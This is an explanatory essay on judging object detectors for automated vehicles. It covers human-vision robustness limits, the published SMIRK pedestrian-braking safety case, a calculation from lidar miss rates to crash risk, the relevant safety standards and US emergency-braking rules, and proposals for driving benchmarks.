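Engineers still have to decide how much fog or glare a detector should cope with. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human vision as the standard. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's judgement, it shouldn't affect the detector's either.

They began by measuring how far people's judgement holds up. About 2,000 people recruited online looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. Some pictures were originals, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or altered brightness, at varying strengths. The same setting can ruin one picture and barely affect another, so the team measured the visible damage to each picture instead:

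$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's visual information remains after a change. $\Delta_v$ is set to 0 for changes that people can't see or that improve the picture. With frost, people's accuracy held steady until $\Delta_v$ reached 0.84, so the software has to be at least as accurate on frosted pictures up to that level as on the originals.

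Hu and colleagues also require the software to give the same answer for the changed picture as for the original, whether or not it is correct. This test doesn't need labels, so a company could run it on recordings from its fleet.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but failing did not necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy. ResNet50 was 99.53% accurate on the original pictures and 99.08% accurate on pictures with added noise. Given the test's margin of error, it would have needed more than 100% on the noisy pictures to pass. The amount of accuracy each network lost is more informative than whether it passed. On ordinary photographs, no network lost more than about half a percentage point on any of the changes. On tiny, low-resolution pictures, the losses ranged from 0.8 to 8 points.

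Comparison with the human limits also showed a weakness in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness benchmark that corrupts images at five fixed strengths. The benchmark covered a narrower range of frost than people can cope with, but a wider range of brightness. A network could therefore do well on the benchmark's frost images and still fail in frost that wouldn't trouble a driver.

Hu and colleagues tested classifiers and left detectors for future work. For a detector, evaluators could add fog to recordings until people started to overlook pedestrians, then require the detector to maintain its recall up to that point. In thicker fog, the system would have to detect that its view is obscured. Collecting the human data takes fairly little effort, since 5,000 judgements for one kind of change require less than 17 minutes of viewing in total. But human eyesight is a low standard for some situations.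 People overlook pedestrians in dark clothes at night, and a car with lidar should do better.

### A published safety case

A developer with all these measurements still has to show that together they are evidence that the system is acceptably safe, which is the purpose of a safety case. Companies rarely publish theirs, but a Swedish group of researchers and engineers published a complete one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its radar finds objects, and a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image to see whether each one is a pedestrian.

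*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) starts from the requirement that the car should brake automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The requirement covers two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian can also kill, and the driver can't prevent it.

The team turned these hazards into limits on the detector's errors for objects that the car would reach within four seconds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in that time, so most of the limits apply to objects within 80 metres. The detector also has to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images a second. The table shows four of the limits and the detector's results on images not used to develop it. Engineers from a separate company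 ran this final check.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the unfamiliarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

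Nearly 4% of the images contained no pedestrian, so the best possible result in the top row was about 96%. The detector alone reported too many false pedestrians, mostly children in poorly fitting bounding boxes and pyramids the team had placed in the road as decoys. So the team added a second network that redraws the detected object. If the copy is poor, the object is probably unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK discards the detection. This self-monitoring cut false detections by a factor of about 14.

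The check also made SMIRK ignore real people. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of the people missed were men. The share of men missed rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the share of women barely changed, from 0.11% to 0.13%. The 7% limit on missed pedestrians allows this. Borg and colleagues give extra attention to children as the most troublesome group, but within 50 metres SMIRK missed only 0.8% of them. A check like this therefore needs the same tests as the detector it monitors, including results by group. A wrong rejection can also persist, because SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected.

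The bottom row of the table shows why outsiders should be able to read safety cases. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail. In the results, the team measured a 2.3% failure rate, compared it with a limit of 3%, and recorded a pass. The limits are also weakly justified. The team adapted most of them from earlier research, took the 93% from an example in a guide to safety cases, and then checked in simulation that they worked, but did not derive them from an acceptable number of crashes.

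Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters. SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25, yet the car hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. Even with instant braking at 6 m/s², the car would have needed 21 metres to stop. But it hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s, when half a second of braking would have slowed it by 3 m/s. The brakes evidently had almost no time to act, which a test of the detector alone would not have shown.

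### From missed scans to crashes

*The missing link* supplies the step that the SMIRK case lacks, a calculation from detection errors to crashes. For each hazard, it multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{crash}\mid\text{situation, misses})\times P(\text{misses}\mid\text{situation})\times P(\text{situation})$$

The worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using the lidar detector PointPillars at ten scans a second. Simulations show that the car is in danger if it stops braking for about half a second at the worst moment, or five scans. The tracker remembers a vehicle through eight missed scans and drops it at the ninth. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed scans out of the 55 in the longest approach. If each scan has a probability $p$ of missing the vehicle, independently of the others, then

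$$P(\text{misses}) \le \sum_{k=14}^{55}\binom{55}{k}p^k(1-p)^{55-k}$$

The researchers measured $p$ on KITTI, using only scans with a vehicle directly ahead and counting only misses of that vehicle. They did this separately for ordinary and crowded scenes, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval to allow for chance.

| Scenes | Scans | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Approaches with 14 or more misses, at the upper limit |
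|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 490 |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but these scenes account for nearly 90% of the calculated risk because the researchers had only 67 scans of them. If the calculation used the measured 4.5% instead of the upper limit, the probability would be about one in ten million. Developers can use this calculation to find where more data would help most. Here, recording more crowded streets would strengthen the safety case more than improving the detector would.

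For both kinds of scene together, the upper limit on the crash rate is about one in 10,000 approaches. If the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction, and junctions are 500 metres apart, that is one crash every 5,000 kilometres. American drivers have a police-reported crash of any kind about once every 850,000 kilometres, which is 170 times as far. The detector's true rate could be far lower, because the calculation uses worst-case assumptions at several steps, but the evidence doesn't show that it is.

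However, the result is too favourable because it assumes that misses are independent. The researchers concede that if the detector misses an unusual vehicle once, it will probably miss it in every scan. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were of a kind that the detector never finds, the car would miss a stopped vehicle on one approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. Developers would need a separate estimate for such vehicles, and would again face the difficulty of measuring rare failures.

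With this method, companies that retrain their detectors often can reuse the analysis of brakes, trackers and junctions. Their engineers only have to measure the new detector's miss rates and recalculate.

### What the standards require

Three documents guide most safety cases for automated vehicles, and none of them contains a minimum detection score. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that can't make out a pedestrian against low sun. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft, describe a process in which developers identify what could go wrong, look for the conditions that could trigger it, and change the system if its response isn't acceptable. Developers then test the system in known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and judge whether the remaining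 risk is small enough. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to the AI components of road vehicles. It covers how developers set safety requirements for a trained network, choose and check its data, and argue that the result is safe. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. Developers have to address perception problems such as gaps in the training data and objects the system has never encountered. They also have to monitor vehicles in service for signs that the assumptions in the safety case were wrong.

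Under all three documents, developers choose and defend their own numerical limits. This makes sense because a campus shuttle and a motorway lorry need different limits, but it also means two companies can both follow a standard and hold their detectors to very different levels of performance.

### Emergency braking on the test track

Track tests have pass marks that apply to the whole car. The main US example is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which regulators completed in 2024. It requires all new light vehicles to have collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). That notice also corrected an error in the test where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking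 Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the systems must intervene at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. At 45 mph, a car with a half-second delay needs 44 metres to stop on a dry road. The rule also tests for false braking by driving the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars.

The rule is not yet in force for carmakers. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to the trouble that cars from the 2025 model year still had avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also proposed a procedure to verify that the system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver, and it asked for data on false braking. The campaign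 group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The 2029 deadline stands until the proposal becomes final, and a court challenge to the rule is on hold, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

Most American buyers already get some form of emergency braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The new rule would require manufacturers to show how well these systems work. Buyers have had little official help comparing the systems' pedestrian safety because NHTSA postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings until the 2027 model year (Shepardson, 2025).

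Europe's consumer programme, Euro NCAP, has tested pedestrian braking for years. It drives cars towards dummies of adults, children and cyclists, by day and at night, including a child dummy that runs out from behind parked cars. Under its 2026 protocols, crash avoidance is one of four parts of a car's rating, alongside safe driving, protection in a crash and help after a crash. The results show whether the car stopped, whichever sensors and software it used, but not how close the detector came to failing, so developers need the component tests as well.

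### Objections

Carmakers may tune a car to the official track tests, just as researchers tune detectors to COCO. The dummies, speeds and positions are public, and a detector could learn to recognise the dummy particularly well. Testers can make this harder by varying the details. Borg and colleagues reran their simulated encounters after randomly changing every number by up to 10%. A track programme could similarly vary speeds, angles and clothing, and test cars bought from a dealer.

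Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Borg and colleagues varied six features, such as the pedestrian's speed and direction, which allow 2,430 combinations. Their 25 tests aimed to include every pair of settings at least once, but they could miss a fault that appears only when three settings coincide, such as when a child runs diagonally in front of a fast car. Still, a car tuned to pass a track test can at least stop for something shaped like a person, which a higher mAP does not guarantee.

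The company that wants approval usually writes the safety case, so it can pick lenient limits, leave out awkward conditions or, as in the SMIRK case, compare a result with a limit other than the one it set. Independent reviewers and public limits would help. Readers can find the SMIRK discrepancy only because the team published everything, including 185 gigabytes of data.

Commercial developers have strong reasons not to do the same. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and the project had to obscure who contributed what. Regulators can get around some of this secrecy, since NHTSA can demand Tesla's detection ranges in fog. A company could also release its results by condition and group while keeping its software and recordings private, but outsiders would have to trust those figures unless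 somebody independent checked them.

A safety evaluation can keep the single number that lets researchers compare a new detector with hundreds of others, which they might object most strongly to losing. Borg and colleagues chose the best version of their own detector by its average precision at an IoU of 0.5, because a simple measure is easier to understand, and then tested that version against the safety limits. Average precision is useful for choosing a version, and a poor choice only for deciding whether that version is good enough.

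Evaluators could also use the stopping-distance formula to report a single number, the highest speed at which a detector meets the tracking requirement without causing more than a set number of phantom brakings per hour. If a detector reliably tracks pedestrians by the time they are 40 metres away on a dry day, but only by 20 metres at night, its maximum speeds are 69 km/h on the dry day and 46 km/h at night. Ranking detectors by the lower speed would reward developers for improving performance in the worst condition. The number depends on an assumed delay and braking rate, but organisers could fix both for everyone, as they already do with IoU thresholds.

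### What a public benchmark could adopt now

Measuring how long a miss lasts requires labelled sequences, which driving datasets such as nuScenes and Argoverse 2 have but collections of separate photographs such as COCO lack. The organisers of driving benchmarks could calculate most of the new scores from boxes that entrants already submit. Argoverse 2 is better suited to this than nuScenes because it has labels ten times a second instead of twice. Between two labelled frames in nuScenes, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres, nearly a third of its stopping distance on a dry road.

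The organisers would pass every entrant's boxes through the same simple tracker. Each entrant would have to declare in advance one confidence threshold for all conditions, so that nobody could use a low threshold when misses are scored and a high one when phantoms are scored. For every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle in the car's path, the scoring program would record the distance at which tracking began and the longest gap in tracking after that. For phantoms, it could use the braking calculation that Kaul and colleagues have already applied to both datasets.

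The results page could then show day, night, dry and wet scenes separately, with the number of encounters beside each result. If a detector tracked all 60 pedestrians in the night scenes in time, the organisers should note that its true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. To estimate the uncertainty in a comparison between two detectors, they should resample whole scenes instead of single frames.

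Two additions would require more from entrants. First, they would have to submit software instead of finished bounding boxes, so that the organisers could measure its delay on a common computer. Second, the software would have to estimate, for each frame, how far the detector can currently see. The organisers could test that estimate by adding fog of known density to some of the recordings and checking whether the estimated range shrinks as the detector starts to miss people.
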